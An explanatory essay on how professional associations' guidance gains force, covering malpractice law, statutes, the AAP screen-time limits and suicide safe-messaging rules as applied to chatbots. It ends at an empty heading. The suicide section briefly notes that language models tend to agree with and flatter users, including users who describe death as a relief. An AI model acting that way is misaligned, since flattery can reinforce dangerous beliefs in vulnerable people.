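# Professional Associations as Standard Setters for AI Behavior in Health

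## What professional associations are and how their guidance gains force

A professional association is a voluntary organization of people who practice a profession. In health care, associations publish rules of conduct for their members, treatment recommendations, public warnings and positions on legislation. They hold no public power and can do little more than expel members, lobby legislatures or criticize companies. But courts, lawmakers, insurers and manufacturers treat much of what they publish as a standard to meet. Some companies that build AI chatbots now do the same, because people ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines and distress, and someone has to decide what a good answer is.

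The American Medical Association (AMA) represents American physicians of every specialty. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) represents about 67,000 pediatricians, according to HealthDay's *HHS Cuts Funding for American Academy of Pediatrics Programs* (2025). The American Psychological Association (APA) represents psychologists. The American Psychiatric Association represents psychiatrists, who are physicians, and publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, which American clinicians use to name and define mental illnesses. The World Medical Association is a federation of national medical associations. Its best-known text is the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles for research on human beings.

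None of these bodies licenses anyone. In the United States, state licensing boards grant and revoke licenses, so a psychologist whom the APA expels can keep seeing patients unless the board revokes their license. In Australia, the Psychology Board of Australia, the regulator since 2010, wrote a code of conduct that applies to every psychologist in the country from December 1, 2025, while the Australian Psychological Society has a separate code of ethics for its members, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology's *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology*.

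Associations are also distinct from government agencies, although the two exchange money and work. In mid-December 2025 two federal health agencies cancelled seven grants to the AAP, worth almost $12 million and about two-thirds of its federal funding for the year. The AAP sued, alleging retaliation for protected speech, and won a temporary order restoring the grants, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *US District Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Restoring Seven Federal Grants* (2026).

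### What associations publish

An ethics code sets rules for the conduct of an association's own members. The American Psychological Association's (APA) *Ethics Code* opens with general principles, which are aspirational, followed by ethical standards, which the APA can enforce. Everyone who joins agrees to follow the standards. Most of them are deliberately broad so that they apply to psychologists in very different jobs, and an act the code doesn't mention is not necessarily ethical or unethical. Such a code is based largely on professional judgment, since few of its rules could be tested in a clinical trial.

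Writing an ethics code is slow. The American Psychological Association (APA) last fully revised its code in 2002, twenty years before ChatGPT existed. The task force writing the next version was about halfway through its work in 2021, the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy reported. Public comment on a draft closed in March 2025, and 66 groups responded, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025). In August 2026 the task force was still presenting a draft, according to the convention program in the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

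A clinical practice guideline recommends how to screen for or treat a condition. For more rigorous guidelines, the association appoints a panel to pose specific questions, researchers search the literature systematically and rate the studies, and the panel grades each recommendation by the strength of the evidence. This usually takes years. Guidelines are not directly binding. In what appears to be a draft of its revised code, the American Psychological Association says that subject specialists write its guidelines and its governing assembly, the Council of Representatives, approves them, but that only the code's standards are enforceable.

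A health advisory is a public statement about a risk, with recommendations to families, companies and lawmakers. It binds no one, including the association's members. The APA issued one on AI chatbots in 2025. Advisories are quicker to produce because a small expert panel and the association's staff can summarize the existing research in months, without waiting for the question to be settled. That suits a new technology, but the recommendations can come well before any direct evidence that they work.

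Policy resolutions state what an association wants, and they are adopted through a process similar to a parliament's. The American Medical Association's *House of Delegates Reference Manual* (2025) describes the procedure. The House has more than 700 voting delegates, most of them from state medical societies and national specialty societies, and it meets twice a year. A delegate ordinarily submits a resolution at least 45 days before the meeting. AMA members comment online for three weeks, and a reference committee drafts recommendations. The committee revises them after hearing testimony in person, and then the whole House votes.

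Each resolution has "whereas" clauses, which describe the problem, and "resolved" clauses, which state the position. Only the resolved clauses become policy, so the adopted text omits the reasons. Sponsors have to supply citations only "if possible or applicable". AMA lawyers may also object to a resolution that requires action from an organization the AMA does not control. The House can therefore urge a technology company to change a product, but a resolution ordering the change could draw that objection before the vote.

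The American Medical Association's Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs adopts ethics opinions itself and presents them to the House of Delegates as information, though a delegate can move to have one debated.

The American Psychological Association's (APA's) Council of Representatives also passes resolutions. In February 2026 it approved updated resolutions on sexual health education, palliative care and antisemitism, among other items, according to SCCAP, the APA's division for clinical child psychologists. Some resolutions last a long time. The APA's *Call for Comments* seeks views on a new version of a child maltreatment resolution that the Council first adopted in 1991.

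### How advice becomes obligation

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is the care, skill and knowledge that similar professionals regard as competent in similar circumstances. Courts give the profession's own view much more weight in malpractice cases than they give the customs of most businesses in other negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind reasonable precaution, so following its customs is no sure defense. A guideline is one kind of evidence of the medical profession's view, but it is not the standard itself. *The Elusive Standard of Care* includes guidelines among the things that people often conflate with the standard.

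The proper weight of that evidence is disputed. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and many courts follow its summaries of the law, called restatements. In 2024 it approved its first restatement of malpractice law. Under it, a doctor's compliance with a relevant and authoritative guideline can by itself support a finding of no negligence, but a patient cannot win merely by showing that the doctor departed from one.

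*In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) illustrates the rule with mammograms. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that the government created, advises women at ordinary risk that they need a scan no more than every two years. Suppose a doctor passes on that advice, and a patient turns out to have stage 3 breast cancer 20 months after her last scan. The doctor can put the Task Force's recommendation before a jury without an expert witness on the standard of care. The patient's case fails if she has only the American Cancer Society's advice to scan every year and no expert witness, because more than one approach can be competent.

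Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object that the rule lets doctors defend themselves by showing that they followed a guideline, but does not let patients prove negligence by showing that a doctor departed from one. They also argue, as Hall relates, that many guidelines are inconsistent or written under conflicts of interest. Neither side is neutral, since Hall helped write the restatement and Stewart and Peck are prominent plaintiffs' lawyers. Hall has the better argument on the asymmetry. A plaintiff has to show that the doctor met no acceptable standard, so proof of meeting one settles more than proof of missing one. On quality, Hall replies that hand-picked expert witnesses have the same faults, which is true but does not improve a bad guideline. The main protection against a bad guideline is that a plaintiff can still call an expert to challenge it.

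Following the guidelines does not guarantee a win in court either. Hall's article mentions a trial in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution about a blood test for prostate cancer. The restatement has force only where courts adopt it, and *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) notes that states may do so at different times and to different degrees.

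**Statutes.** A legislature can give outside recommendations legal force by referring to them in a statute. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires many health plans to cover certain preventive services at no charge to the patient, and it takes the list of services from several expert bodies. One source is Bright Futures, the AAP's schedule of screenings for each well-child visit. The schedule predated the Act and became binding through it, as the Guttmacher Institute explained.

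Under an agreement with the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, the AAP convenes a panel that reviews the evidence and takes public comment. HRSA then decides whether to accept the panel's recommendations in whole, in part or not at all, and insurers must cover what it accepts. HRSA's *Update to the Bright Futures Periodicity Schedule* (2024) describes minor changes to six footnotes, which drew comments from 25 respondents. HRSA accepted the changes on December 29, 2023, and nobody's coverage changed. HRSA was also one of the two agencies that cancelled the AAP's grants in 2025.

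Section 2936 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the state's psychology licensing board to adopt the APA's ethics code and apply it as the "accepted standard of care" in licensing examinations and disciplinary cases. A California psychologist who never joined the APA can therefore face discipline under its code. Oregon's board has also adopted the code, but its *Code of Professional Conduct* specifies the 2010 version with the 2017 amendment. When the APA finishes its revision, Oregon psychologists will remain under the old text until the board amends its rule.

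Insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. For mental health and addiction care, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 855* (2020) requires them to use the latest criteria from "the nonprofit professional association for the relevant clinical specialty", as quoted in *CA Approves New Parity Law Expanding Coverage*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. A plan that wants to end a patient's stay in residential addiction treatment must therefore apply the association's criteria instead of its own.

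The California law also covers any disorder in the latest edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual or the World Health Organization's equivalent (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2020). Unlike Oregon, which adopted one fixed edition of a private text, California adopted all future editions in advance. If the American Psychiatric Association adds a disorder to its manual, insurers' duties in California can grow without a legislative vote.

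A manufacturer can voluntarily build an association's guidance into a product. Automated external defibrillators, for example, give spoken instructions to a bystander during a cardiac arrest. When the American Heart Association changed its recommendation from three shocks in a row to one shock followed immediately by CPR, Defibtech revised its device's behavior and voice prompts to match. Owners could install the update from a data card in under two minutes, according to DentistryIQ's *AEDs being shipped meet new AHA CPR, Emergency Care guidelines*. DentistryIQ's *New automated external defibrillators comply with heart guidelines* (2006) reports that a competitor, Welch Allyn, announced new models that followed the same guidelines.

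Both reports repeat the companies' own marketing. The American Heart Association is a health charity, so the parallel with a professional association is loose. The parallel with a chatbot is closer, because an outside body's recommendation became the words a machine speaks to an untrained person in an emergency.

### How a written rule reaches an AI model

The first four routes were built for people and institutions. A chatbot has no license for a board to revoke, and courts and legislatures have only begun to decide how far malpractice standards reach software. For now, much depends on which guidance AI companies choose to copy into their model specifications, the written statements of how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

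A rule in a specification affects what a model does only if developers use it to change the model or the software around it. A simple example is a rule that when a user describes signs of a stroke, the answer should start by urging a call for an ambulance.

Training is the deepest of the available methods. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then train it on sample conversations that follow the rule, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make similar answers more likely. They can also have the model produce several answers to one question, which a person or another model grades against a rubric (a list of criteria), and adjust the numbers to favor high-scoring answers. The model develops a tendency to follow the rule, which will usually extend to descriptions of a stroke that nobody thought to include but will sometimes fail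 on one. When it fails, there is no line of code that an engineer could find and correct.

Using a system prompt takes less work. This is text that the company, or another business using the model, places before the user's first message. An engineer can add or delete the stroke rule there in minutes, but the model may follow it less faithfully late in a long conversation.

A classifier is a model separate from the chatbot, usually a small one, that estimates the probability that a message belongs to some category, such as a medical emergency. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software can block the chatbot's answer, pass the conversation to a different model or display an emergency number. Lowering the threshold catches more real strokes but also interrupts more harmless conversations, such as those with students writing essays about strokes.

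Developers also use graded tests, in which they ask the model a fixed set of questions and score the answers on a rubric. The stroke rubric might award 10 points for urging an ambulance call at once and 3 for asking when the symptoms began, and subtract 8 for suggesting rest. An answer that urged the call but also suggested lying down for a while would earn 2 points out of a possible 13. Whoever sets those point values decides what the rule means. The test itself doesn't change the model, but its results can persuade a company to retrain the model or delay a release.

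### Four questions for each case

Guidance is easier to apply to AI when it is precise. A company can turn "One shock, then CPR" into a voice prompt or a rubric almost word for word, but if it adopts a duty to avoid harm, it has to supply most of the content itself. A fair test of precision is whether two people grading the same chatbot answer against the guidance would reach the same verdict.

A professional association may have plenty of evidence that a problem exists but hardly any that its recommended remedy works.

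The Eleventh Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, considered whether an association's own interests should limit the weight of its guidelines. A woman with cancer alleged that laboratory staff had missed abnormal cells on her Pap smears. Two pathology societies had published guidelines for reviewing such slides in litigation. The guidelines required a plaintiff's expert to examine the slides blind, mixed in with other patients' slides, but did not require this of the laboratory's expert, who had not done so in this case. The trial judge relied on the guidelines to exclude the patient's expert. The appeals court reversed, holding that what proves a breach is "a decision to be made by courts, not by self-interested associations".

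The same court willingly relied on an atlas of abnormal cells that one of the two societies maintained, because laboratories used it in their daily work. The conflict of interest was in a particular document, and an association's reputation would have been a poor way to detect it.

The force of guidance depends partly on who adopted it and in what form. California's psychology board must adopt a text whole, while HRSA may accept part of one. An adopter can also choose a single edition or commit itself to every later one. A company that follows guidance voluntarily can drop it in the next software update, but an insurer bound by Senate Bill 855 has to wait for the legislature to change the law.

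## Pediatricians' limits on children's screen time

The AAP's limits on children's screen time are probably the best-known numerical limits a medical association has set for a consumer technology. The AAP advised against television before age two and, from 2001, against more than two hours of entertainment media a day for older children. In 2016 it set a limit of one hour a day for ages two to five. These limits were precise and easy to check, but the evidence for the exact figures was weak, and most small children exceeded them. In January 2026 the AAP replaced them with a policy that sets no daily limit.

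### The statements from 1999 to 2016

In January 1985, an AAP task force warned that children aged 2 to 12 watched an average of 25 hours of television a week, and that too much viewing could lead to violence and poor schoolwork, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Warn of Hazards of TV Viewing by Children*.

On August 2, 1999, the AAP told pediatricians to urge parents to "avoid television viewing for children under the age of two years". *Teletubbies*, a series that appealed to toddlers, had started on American public television the year before. Bedford (1999) reported in *Pediatricians again advise against TV for very young kids* that no reliable research then existed on how television affected children that young. The AAP relied instead on research on early brain development, which suggested that babies need direct contact with their caregivers.

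PBS, the public broadcaster, did not dispute the advice but said that babies were already watching and ought to see something good. Steve Shelov, who headed pediatrics at a Brooklyn hospital, called the policy "a little too extreme" but thought it sometimes took an extreme position to get people's attention.

The AAP then set a limit for older children in *Children, Adolescents, and Television* (2001), which advised parents to allow "no more than 1 to 2 hours of quality programming per day". The AAP cited 48 sources in the statement but none for this limit, and it did not explain how research on violence, obesity and school performance led to one or two hours. Children at the time spent about six and a half hours a day with media of all kinds, so many families would have had to cut use by at least two-thirds to follow the advice. The AAP added that its recommendations were not a standard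 of medical care. It asked the entertainment industry, in general terms, to follow the ratings system, make more educational programs and take responsibility for what it produced.

By 2011, three studies of infants had linked heavy viewing to delayed speech, and in experiments, children aged 12 to 18 months learned more from a live person than from a screen. The AAP's *Media Use by Children Younger Than 2 Years* (2011) renewed the advice against media before age two. It also acknowledged that the findings on delayed speech "cannot show causality", because parents may be more likely to put a child with poor language skills in front of the television.

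The council complained that journalists often misquoted the 1999 rule as "no" media exposure, when the AAP had only discouraged it. Parents could easily miss that distinction, and the Los Angeles Times headline *No TV for Kids Under Age 2, Doctors Say* (1999) fairly summarized advice to avoid television. In any case, 90% of parents said that their children under two watched some electronic media. Only 15% said that their pediatrician discussed media with them, so parents who knew the rule had probably heard it from the news.

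A 2013 statement kept the two-hour limit for entertainment, although the average eight-year-old was by then spending eight hours a day with media, according to Scientific American's *Pediatricians*. The statement also encouraged each family to write a media plan with its own rules. "We're not media-bashers," Marjorie Hogan, one of the statement's lead authors, said in GMA Network's *Pediatricians' group in US calls for limits on kids' screen time*.

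In October 2016 the AAP lifted its advice against all media before age two (Samuels, 2016, *Pediatricians Shift Stance on Electronic Media Use for Young Children*). It now advised against media before 18 months, except for video calls. It told parents who wanted to introduce media between 18 and 24 months to choose good programs and watch them with the child, which was close to what PBS had argued in 1999. For ages two to five, the limit was one hour a day of high-quality programming. The AAP was not quite consistent about the youngest children. In *Media and Young Minds* (2016), it told pediatricians to discourage screens before 18 months but told families to avoid them before "18 to 24 months".

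In its 2016 statement, the AAP also asked more of companies than it had in earlier ones. It asked them to stop making apps for children under 18 months until someone had demonstrated a benefit, and to remove advertising from young children's apps. It also wanted them to stop autoplaying videos by default and to build tools into devices that would help parents monitor and limit use.

### The evidence for an exact number

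To justify a particular limit, researchers need to know how harm changes with each additional hour of screen time (the dose-response relationship). Finding that heavy viewers fare worse than light viewers is not enough, because that result is equally consistent with a 30-minute limit and a three-hour one.

In 2016 the AAP noted that many studies of obesity had used two hours a day as a cutoff. These studies compare children above the cutoff with children below it, but because the researchers chose the cutoff in advance, the results cannot show that two hours is the right limit. The AAP also cited a study of two-year-olds whose body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, rose with every additional hour of media per week. This steady rise supports less viewing but does not show that the limit should be one hour a day.

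The AAP nevertheless called the evidence "sufficient" for a one-hour limit, which it said would leave time for other activities and form habits associated with a lower risk of obesity later. Leaving time for other activities is a sensible reason to have some limit, but how to divide a child's day is a judgment, and the AAP could have defended 90 minutes in the same way. Healio's *AAP recommends 1-hour limit on digital media use for preschoolers* (2016) described the limit as one to keep until evidence of a benefit appeared. That is a reasonable precaution for a new technology, provided the association makes clear that it is a precaution.

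Some research supports a one-hour limit. Young children who used screens for two hours a day, or for three or more, had more reported behavioral problems than those who used them for one. But the AAP had pointed out that infants with a difficult temperament watch more television, and that parents are more likely to give a device to a toddler with social or emotional delays to calm the child. Existing differences between the children may therefore explain some of the difference in behavioral problems.

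*The Relationships between Screen Use and Health Indicators*, a meta-analysis of studies of children under five, found strong evidence that heavy screen use is associated with excess weight and shorter sleep. The evidence on thinking and social skills was inconclusive. The paper called for more dose-response studies to inform the limits that several organizations had already published.

### Adoption by other organizations

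In April 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, issued its own limits, recommending no screen time before age two and no more than an hour a day from age two up to five. The limits are part of the WHO's *Guidelines on Physical Activity, Sedentary Behaviour and Sleep for Children* (2019), which describe how a young child should spend 24 hours but not how families should achieve this.

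The WHO's expert panel rated the overall evidence as "very low" in quality and still made "strong" recommendations, Health Policy Watch reported. The WHO's grading method allows this. The quality rating describes how far to trust the estimated effects, while the strength of a recommendation also depends on benefits, harms, values and fairness. The panel judged that more play, more sleep and less sitting in front of screens would do more good than harm.

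Critics objected to the combination. The panel relied mainly on a 2017 review of 54 papers on screens and obesity, and the reviewers had rated all but one as very low quality, according to The Conversation. Kevin McConway, a statistician at Britain's Open University, asked in Medical Xpress (2019) whether rules affecting millions of families should rest on such evidence. The WHO's reasoning supports reducing screen time in general, since an hour less television is unlikely to hurt a three-year-old, but it does not justify setting the limit at exactly one hour. It also makes little allowance for parents who need their children occupied while they cook dinner.

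The WHO's screen time limits closely resemble those the AAP published three years earlier, but this is weak evidence that the WHO took them from the AAP. The WHO attributed its guideline to a 2016 request from its Commission on Ending Childhood Obesity. Australia's health department and a group of Canadian researchers had also published 24-hour guidelines for young children in 2017, and all of these bodies were reading much the same studies.

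National pediatric societies issued their own versions. *Translating screen-media guidance into caregiver practices* (2026) credits the AAP as the first to stress what children watch and with whom. The Canadian Paediatric Society followed in 2017 and the Indian Academy of Pediatrics in 2022. This sequence makes influence plausible but does not establish who copied whom. Researchers are the clearest adopters, since dozens of teams measured children's habits against the AAP's limits or similar ones.

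Schools, meanwhile, moved toward more screen use. Coffey (2026) reported in *New AAP ‘Screen Time’ Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* that most schools now give each student a device. This made a child's total screen hours less and less informative, though it did not contradict the two-hour limit, which covered only entertainment.

The AAP's influence on phones is harder to judge. It asked for built-in limits in 2016, and most phones now have settings that schedule time away from the phone, as Radesky notes in *Connecting policy to practice*. Only the order of events connects the two, and phone makers had other reasons to add such settings, including adults who wanted to use their own phones less. The AAP did not get its way on autoplay, and ten years after first asking companies to turn it off by default, it asked again.

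### How many children stayed within the limits

The best estimate of how many children stay within the limits comes from a meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics*, which the University of Calgary (2022) summarized. The meta-analysis combined 95 samples from 63 studies, covering 89,163 children, with data from 1999 to 2018. In these studies, 24.7% of children under two had no screen time, and 35.6% of children aged two to five stayed within one hour a day. In studies that used a two-hour limit for the older group, 56% stayed within it.

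These figures are less precise than they look. Most of the studies used questionnaires, which found 34% compliance among children under two, compared with 18% in interviews. Parents may have misremembered, or given the answer they thought they should. Where a study reported each device separately, the researchers counted only television, so some of the children counted as compliant were probably over the limit. Results also varied greatly between studies.

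Most of the samples behind the one-hour figure date from before 2016, when the AAP adopted that limit. Some of those families lived in countries that already had a similar rule, but many American parents in the early studies would have heard of a two-hour limit, if any. The percentages therefore describe what children did more than how parents responded to advice. They also can't show whether the advice reduced viewing, because the studies had no comparison group of parents who had never encountered it, and a family that cut back from four hours to two still counts as exceeding the one-hour limit.

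Compliance among children under two was higher in more recent samples, which might reflect growing awareness of the rule. Children aged two to five showed no such trend. All of the data predate the pandemic, and the University of Calgary cited estimates that screen time had at least doubled since.

Newer figures are patchier. Khobragade and Shenoy (2025), in *Screen Time Among Under-Five Children in India*, pooled ten studies and found an average of 2.22 hours a day, more than twice the WHO limit for even the oldest of these children. *Associations between Adherence to Combinations of 24-h Movement Guidelines and Overweight* reports that 33.7% of a sample of Japanese preschoolers met the screen limit. It also cites figures of 14% for the United States, 17.3% for Australia, 24.4% for Canada, 70.2% for Singapore and 88.2% for China. Differences this large probably reflect how each team chose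 and questioned families, as well as how much the children watched.

### Why the AAP gave up the hours

On January 20, 2026, the AAP published *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents*, a policy that replaces its earlier guidance on media. The AAP uses "digital ecosystem" to mean everything from television and games to social media and voice assistants, together with the businesses and laws that shape them.

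Libby Milkovich, a co-author, told Coffey that the AAP dropped the limits because the old advice was based on studies of television, which are hard to apply to today's devices, and had become "almost impossible" for parents. She also wanted to relieve parents of shame over something that companies design to be hard to put down. Tiffany Munzer, the lead author, said in Reach Out and Read's *The New AAP Digital Media Guidance* (2026) that advice about screen time alone was not meeting families' needs, because many products exist to hold children's attention and collect their data.

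The AAP no longer sets a numerical limit on children's screen time, but it is still concerned about long hours. In her guide for parents, *Helping Kids Thrive in a Digital World*, Munzer links heavy solo use in early childhood to problems with language and social skills, and writes that the outcome depends partly on the number of hours.

Parents now get the "5 Cs" to think about: the individual child, the content, whether the child relies on screens to stay calm, what else the screens crowd out, and communication within the family. These fit real families better than time limits do, but they are much less precise, and two pediatricians could easily disagree about whether a family is doing well on them. Milkovich acknowledged that people want concrete, easy advice and that nuance is hard to communicate.

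The AAP's requests to companies are now more concrete than its advice to parents. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) asked companies to turn off autoplay by default, stop targeting advertising at minors and let users switch off feeds selected by an algorithm. It also asked that platforms used by minors have a child safety team that reports directly to company leaders. An inspector could check most of these, though the request for "child-centered" design is as open to interpretation as the 5 Cs. The AAP also asked lawmakers to invest in childcare, paid parental leave and libraries, reasoning that families with better options will rely less on screens.

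The evidence for these remedies is still limited. Munzer described research that found children who struggle to regulate their emotions had more trouble with apps containing many features meant to prolong use. This is reason to suspect the features, but it does not show how much children would benefit if companies removed them. Munzer also said that close relationships with caregivers affect well-being more than screen time does, but noted that some of the supporting studies measured families only once.

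The AAP put off writing a separate policy on AI. Munzer explained that the evidence was changing quickly and that the authors wanted more of it first. Coffey reported in February 2026 that the AAP was working on one report about AI in pediatric medicine and another with a broader focus. In 1999, the AAP had issued a rule for infants without any reliable study of television's effects on them. Waiting should produce better-supported advice, but parents and companies have to make decisions in the meantime. The APA had already published advice on adolescents and AI.

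### The numbers after their withdrawal

The old limits still appear in recent research. *Screen Time, Unhealthy Eating Behaviors, and Associated Health Risks in Children*, a 2026 review, presents them as broadly agreed internationally and names the AAP among the sources. *Screen time and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in children*, a meta-analysis from the same year, recommends reinforcing the rule of no screens before age two and limited daily hours after that.

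The AAP's limit of "one hour a day" is short enough to fit in a headline, a survey question or a doctor's parting remark, and it appeared in all three without the caveats that the AAP had printed beside it. Its brevity also makes it hard to withdraw. The guidance that replaced it takes several pages to explain, and anyone turning it into a survey question has to decide what it means.

AAP policy statements expire automatically after five years unless the association reaffirms, revises or retires them, but this doesn't update copies of the text elsewhere. If a developer had copied the one-hour limit from 2016 into a chatbot's instructions, the chatbot would keep giving it to parents until someone at the company noticed that the AAP had changed its advice. That person would then have to decide whether to follow the AAP in dropping the number or use the one in the WHO guideline.

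## Suicide-prevention guidelines, from newspapers to chatbots

Safe messaging guidelines are rules for speaking publicly about suicide in ways that avoid prompting imitation and encourage people to seek help. Suicide-prevention associations, charities and the WHO wrote them for journalists, and technology companies later adopted parts of them. Because they concern the wording of a message, they come closer to specifying what a chatbot should say than screen time limits did, which told families what to do. They are also better supported by evidence, although some rules have much more support than others.

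### Imitation, coping and the reporting rules

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide. It is named after Werther, the hero of a 1774 novel by Goethe, whose fictional death reportedly led young men across Europe to imitate it. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Readers may identify with the person who died, especially if that person was famous. Heavy coverage may make suicide look like an ordinary response to trouble. Details of how someone died may also influence a reader who is already considering suicide.

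Coverage may also protect people. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories about people who came through a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who gives up his plan to kill himself when three boys remind him of other ways to cope.

Under the WHO's guidelines and the similar national ones, journalists should not glorify suicide, discuss methods or repeatedly report the same death. They should also mention treatable mental illness, tell readers where to find help and convey that suicide is preventable. According to Nieman Lab, the American version, published by the charity Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, also includes advice to treat suicide as a public health issue and to avoid pictures of grieving relatives or language that ties suicide to heroism.

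Most of these rules are precise enough to check. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, turned 15 guidelines from around the world into a checklist for newspaper articles. After about 40 hours of training, the people applying it agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. "Avoid sensationalism" was harder to check, so the researchers used approximate measures such as sentence length and the share of emotional words.

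### Evidence on imitation

Suicides on Vienna's subway, which opened in 1978, rose sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and launched a campaign to persuade journalists to follow them. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck report in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* that coverage changed markedly, and that subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% from the first half of 1987 to the second. The number fell from 19 to 3, according to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, and stayed fairly low through 1996.

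A before-and-after comparison in one city cannot prove that the guidelines caused the decline. The association acted when the numbers were unusually high, and such numbers often drop on their own. An earlier analysis of the same subway system found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports. Still, chance does not easily explain a decline that lasted for years.

National figures are a better test. After the guidelines, Austria had an estimated 81 fewer suicides per year (95% confidence interval 13 to 149). Most of the reduction came from the region where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. An improving economy or better treatment would probably have helped the other regions too, so this pattern makes it more plausible that the coverage had an effect. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the interval is wide.

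A 2020 meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined studies that compared suicides before and up to two months after media reports. Across 14 studies, suicides rose 13% after reports of a celebrity's suicide (confidence interval 8% to 18%). Across 11 studies in which the media reported the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose 30%.

General reporting on suicide showed no association with later deaths. Only five studies examined this, and they counted every kind of article together, so the effects of harmful and helpful articles may have cancelled out.

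The meta-analysis has the same weakness as the Vienna figures, because nobody can randomly assign celebrity deaths or news coverage to countries. Studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished. Three of the 14 studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowered the estimated increase from 13% to 10%.

None of the studies checked whether the articles followed the guidelines. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues call guidelines the best available intervention, which is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it. The 30% figure supports the rule against describing methods more directly than any other figure, but it compares deaths before and after the coverage, not coverage that described a method with coverage that left it out.

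### Evidence on stories of coping

The 2010 Austrian study gave the Papageno effect its name. The researchers collected 497 articles that mentioned suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. They compared suicide rates in each newspaper's main area of circulation in the week after publication with those in an earlier week. They also used a statistical method to sort the articles into four groups. Suicide rates fell on average only after articles in the "mastery of crisis" group, which made up about 9% of the total. These articles mostly described people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope.

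The correlation was −0.11, so whether an article belonged to this group accounted for only about 1% of the variation in suicide rates. No one knew whether the people who died had read the articles. The researchers also tested dozens of article features, so a few associations would probably have appeared by chance.

The study also found that suicides tended to rise slightly after the 28 articles that gave contact details for a support service, as the guidelines recommend. This may be because such details often appeared in long articles that also contained alarming claims, and the association fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers accounted for other features. The result is no reason to stop printing helpline numbers, but it offers no evidence that they protect readers. Technology companies have copied this part of the guidelines more widely than any other.

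Later experiments strengthened the evidence for the Papageno effect. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled trials that randomly assigned people to see either a story of recovery or something else. The stories reduced suicidal thoughts among people with some vulnerability, but there wasn't enough evidence that they made people more willing to seek help. Six of the eight trials took place in Austria and two in Australia, according to Sweden's public health agency, Folkhälsomyndigheten.

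*Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) reports a similar experiment with influencers' posts about hope and recovery. The posts reduced suicidal thoughts, especially among people who had more of them at the start, and this time also increased people's intention to seek help. Random assignment makes these trials much better evidence of cause and effect than the newspaper studies. However, the trials measured thoughts and intentions, and most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

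### From newspapers to platforms

Search engines have shown crisis numbers in response to searches about suicide for more than a decade, as Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) note in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. This practice applies only one rule from the guidelines, which is to tell people where to find help. A newspaper can print the number under every article on suicide, but a search engine's operator has to decide which searches should trigger it. The search engine can also show a helpline for the user's country.

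Social media companies adopted more of the guidelines' content. Facebook and Instagram, for example, prohibit posts that encourage suicide but let people describe their own struggles and recovery. This roughly follows the distinction between coverage that invites imitation and coverage that shows coping. The distinction is harder to apply on social media than in a newsroom because most people who post have never heard of the guidelines.

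Orygen, a youth mental health organization in Melbourne, first published the #chatsafe guidelines in 2018 for young people who discuss suicide online. They cover how to post about one's own suicidal feelings, how to write about someone who has died and how to respond to a person who may be at risk. To develop them, researchers asked young people and suicide-prevention professionals to rate proposed advice, and kept what most raters endorsed. This procedure shows that people agree on the advice but doesn't test whether following it prevents suicides.

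#chatsafe significantly extends the newspaper rules by also covering what to write to one person who has just said something worrying. The newspaper rules are designed for writers who address strangers and never hear back.

### Applying the rules to a private conversation

According to Bentley and colleagues (2026), OpenAI reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Unlike a newspaper editor, who knows nothing about individual readers, a chatbot can ask users questions and adapt its answers.

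The rule against describing methods applies well to chatbots, and it may matter more in a conversation because a user can keep asking for details that a newspaper would leave out. The rule against repeated coverage of the same death has no obvious equivalent. Avoiding glorification is more complicated because the user may describe death as a relief, and language models tend to agree with and flatter users (sycophancy). The newspaper rules offer little help when a user asks for a short story about suicide. Refusing would block legitimate fiction, but the story may be about the user.

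The largest gap in newspaper guidelines is that they offer a person in crisis nothing beyond a helpline number. Clinicians and crisis workers offer more, and Saltz and Leibowicz describe some of their practices. A crisis worker asks directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and has a plan. A therapist acknowledges the person's pain but gently questions conclusions such as "I am a burden". Together they may write a safety plan, which goes beyond a referral to 988, the American crisis line, by listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and by including steps to reduce access to anything dangerous.

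Clinical practice doesn't fully apply to chatbots either. The strongest predictor of suicide is past behavior, especially previous attempts, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Even clinicians predict suicide poorly. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If a company called the police for everyone its software flagged as high risk, many of those calls would be about people who were not going to die by suicide.

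### How chatbots have performed

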